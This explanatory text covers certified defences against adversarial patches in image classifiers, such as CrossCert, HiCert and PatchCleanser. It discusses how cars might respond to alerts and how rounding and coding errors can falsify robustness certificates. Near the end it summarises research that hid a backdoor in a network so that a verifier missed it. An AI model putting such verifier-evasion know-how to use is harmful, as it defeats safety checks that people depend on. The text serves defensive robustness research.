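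With τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies almost every image that the network classifies correctly, but it also raises an alert on nearly half of them when there is no attack. With τ = 1, it would raise an alert on every image and certify them all. Certified accuracy for attack detection is therefore meaningful only alongside the false alert rate.

Many false alerts may be acceptable at a checkpoint that can send doubtful images to a human inspector. Zhou and colleagues also attacked the defences on ImageNet. In one comparison, HiCert with τ = 0.8 caught every harmful patch the attack produced for 94% of the images, while the simpler method did so for 67.2%.

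### Alerts that an attacker wants

An attacker may be satisfied with a constant alert if it makes the car stop or ignore a sign. The unwavering certificate in *CrossCert* rules this out by guaranteeing the right label without an alert. Adding the simple masking alert to PatchCleanser wouldn't provide this guarantee, because the alert would go off whenever the masked predictions disagree, even if PatchCleanser then recovered the correct label. Those are the cases where PatchCleanser is most useful.

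Zhou and colleagues instead run two recovery defences, PatchCleanser and a voting defence, and raise an alert when their labels differ. If both defences have a certificate for the same label on the clean image, both return that label under every allowed attack, so there is no alert. If only one has a certificate, an attack that makes the other return a different label raises an alert.

PatchCleanser also needed a slight change. In its second round, the original version examines only the minority predictions and may return a certified label by elimination, just as it may a label with no guarantee. The revised version examines every first mask, so a certified label always passes the second round. An alert can therefore accompany any label returned by elimination without affecting the certified ones.

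CrossCert gave unwavering certificates to 39.52% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch and 35.48% against a 3% patch. An attacker using a 2% patch may therefore be able to force an alert on the remaining 60% or so. CrossCert certified at least attack detection for 63.15% of images against the 2% patch, compared with 73.98% for ViP, which provides no unwavering certificates.

### What the car does after an alert

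If a car brakes hard after every alert, anyone with a suitable sticker can stop traffic, but if the car ignores the sign instead, the attacker has in effect hidden the sign.

A more cautious response is to treat the sign as unread. The car could consult a map or wait for a frame without an alert, while slowing enough that it can still stop at the line. A false alert then causes only a short delay, but these delays become a burden if a quarter of ordinary signs trigger alerts.

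Waiting for several consecutive alerts would filter out some false ones. At 30 frames per second, ten frames take a third of a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 4.6 metres. The car must not act on the suspicious label during that time, because attack detection protects the car only if it responds to every alert.

Any response the designer chooses needs testing in the complete vehicle. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, emergency braking made some accidents more likely because it overrode the driver. The certified figures for CrossCert and HiCert apply to single images, so they don't show which response would be safest.

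### Rounding errors and faulty code

All these proofs assume that the computer carries out the stated calculation exactly. Computers round their numbers, and this can make a certificate false. In single precision, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of 1, because the sum is rounded back to 16,777,216. Subtracting first would give the right answer.

Zombori and colleagues exploited this kind of error in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). They built networks whose true robustness differed radically from the verifier's result, and hid a backdoor that the verifier missed. Adding tiny changes to the network's weights stopped their attack, but they expected others to be possible. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), also found inputs that disproved a verifier's claims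 about an existing network. The standard fix for bound propagation is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact result.

Randomized smoothing has a similar problem because its proof assumes exact Gaussian noise. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022), Voráček and Hein constructed a case with a certified radius of 1.26 and an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. They proposed a corrected method that runs at essentially the same speed.

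Masking defences avoid long chains of bounds, but they need the same masked image to get the same label every time. On a graphics card, changing the number of images processed together can change the order of additions, and the resulting rounding difference can change the label when the top scores are nearly tied. Developers can fix the order of operations, or certify a label only if its score leads by more than the largest possible rounding error.

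Ordinary programming mistakes can also invalidate a proof. For example, if a programmer spaced PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks 34 pixels apart instead of 33, no mask would fully cover a 32-pixel patch on pixels 33 to 64. The reported accuracy might hardly change, but the guarantee would be false. A short test that checks all 37,249 patch positions would find the mistake without running the network.

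Published results need similar checks. Zhou and colleagues note that the main tables in the paper on PatchCensor, another attack detection method, used the same name for different metrics. A later version of the paper corrected this, but the traffic-sign figures in its main table still contradicted its detailed results.

Cullen and colleagues recommend following the example of OpenDP, which reviews both proofs and the code that implements them. OpenDP is an open-source project for differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data by adding noise to published statistics. Researchers in that field have also found attacks that exploit rounding.
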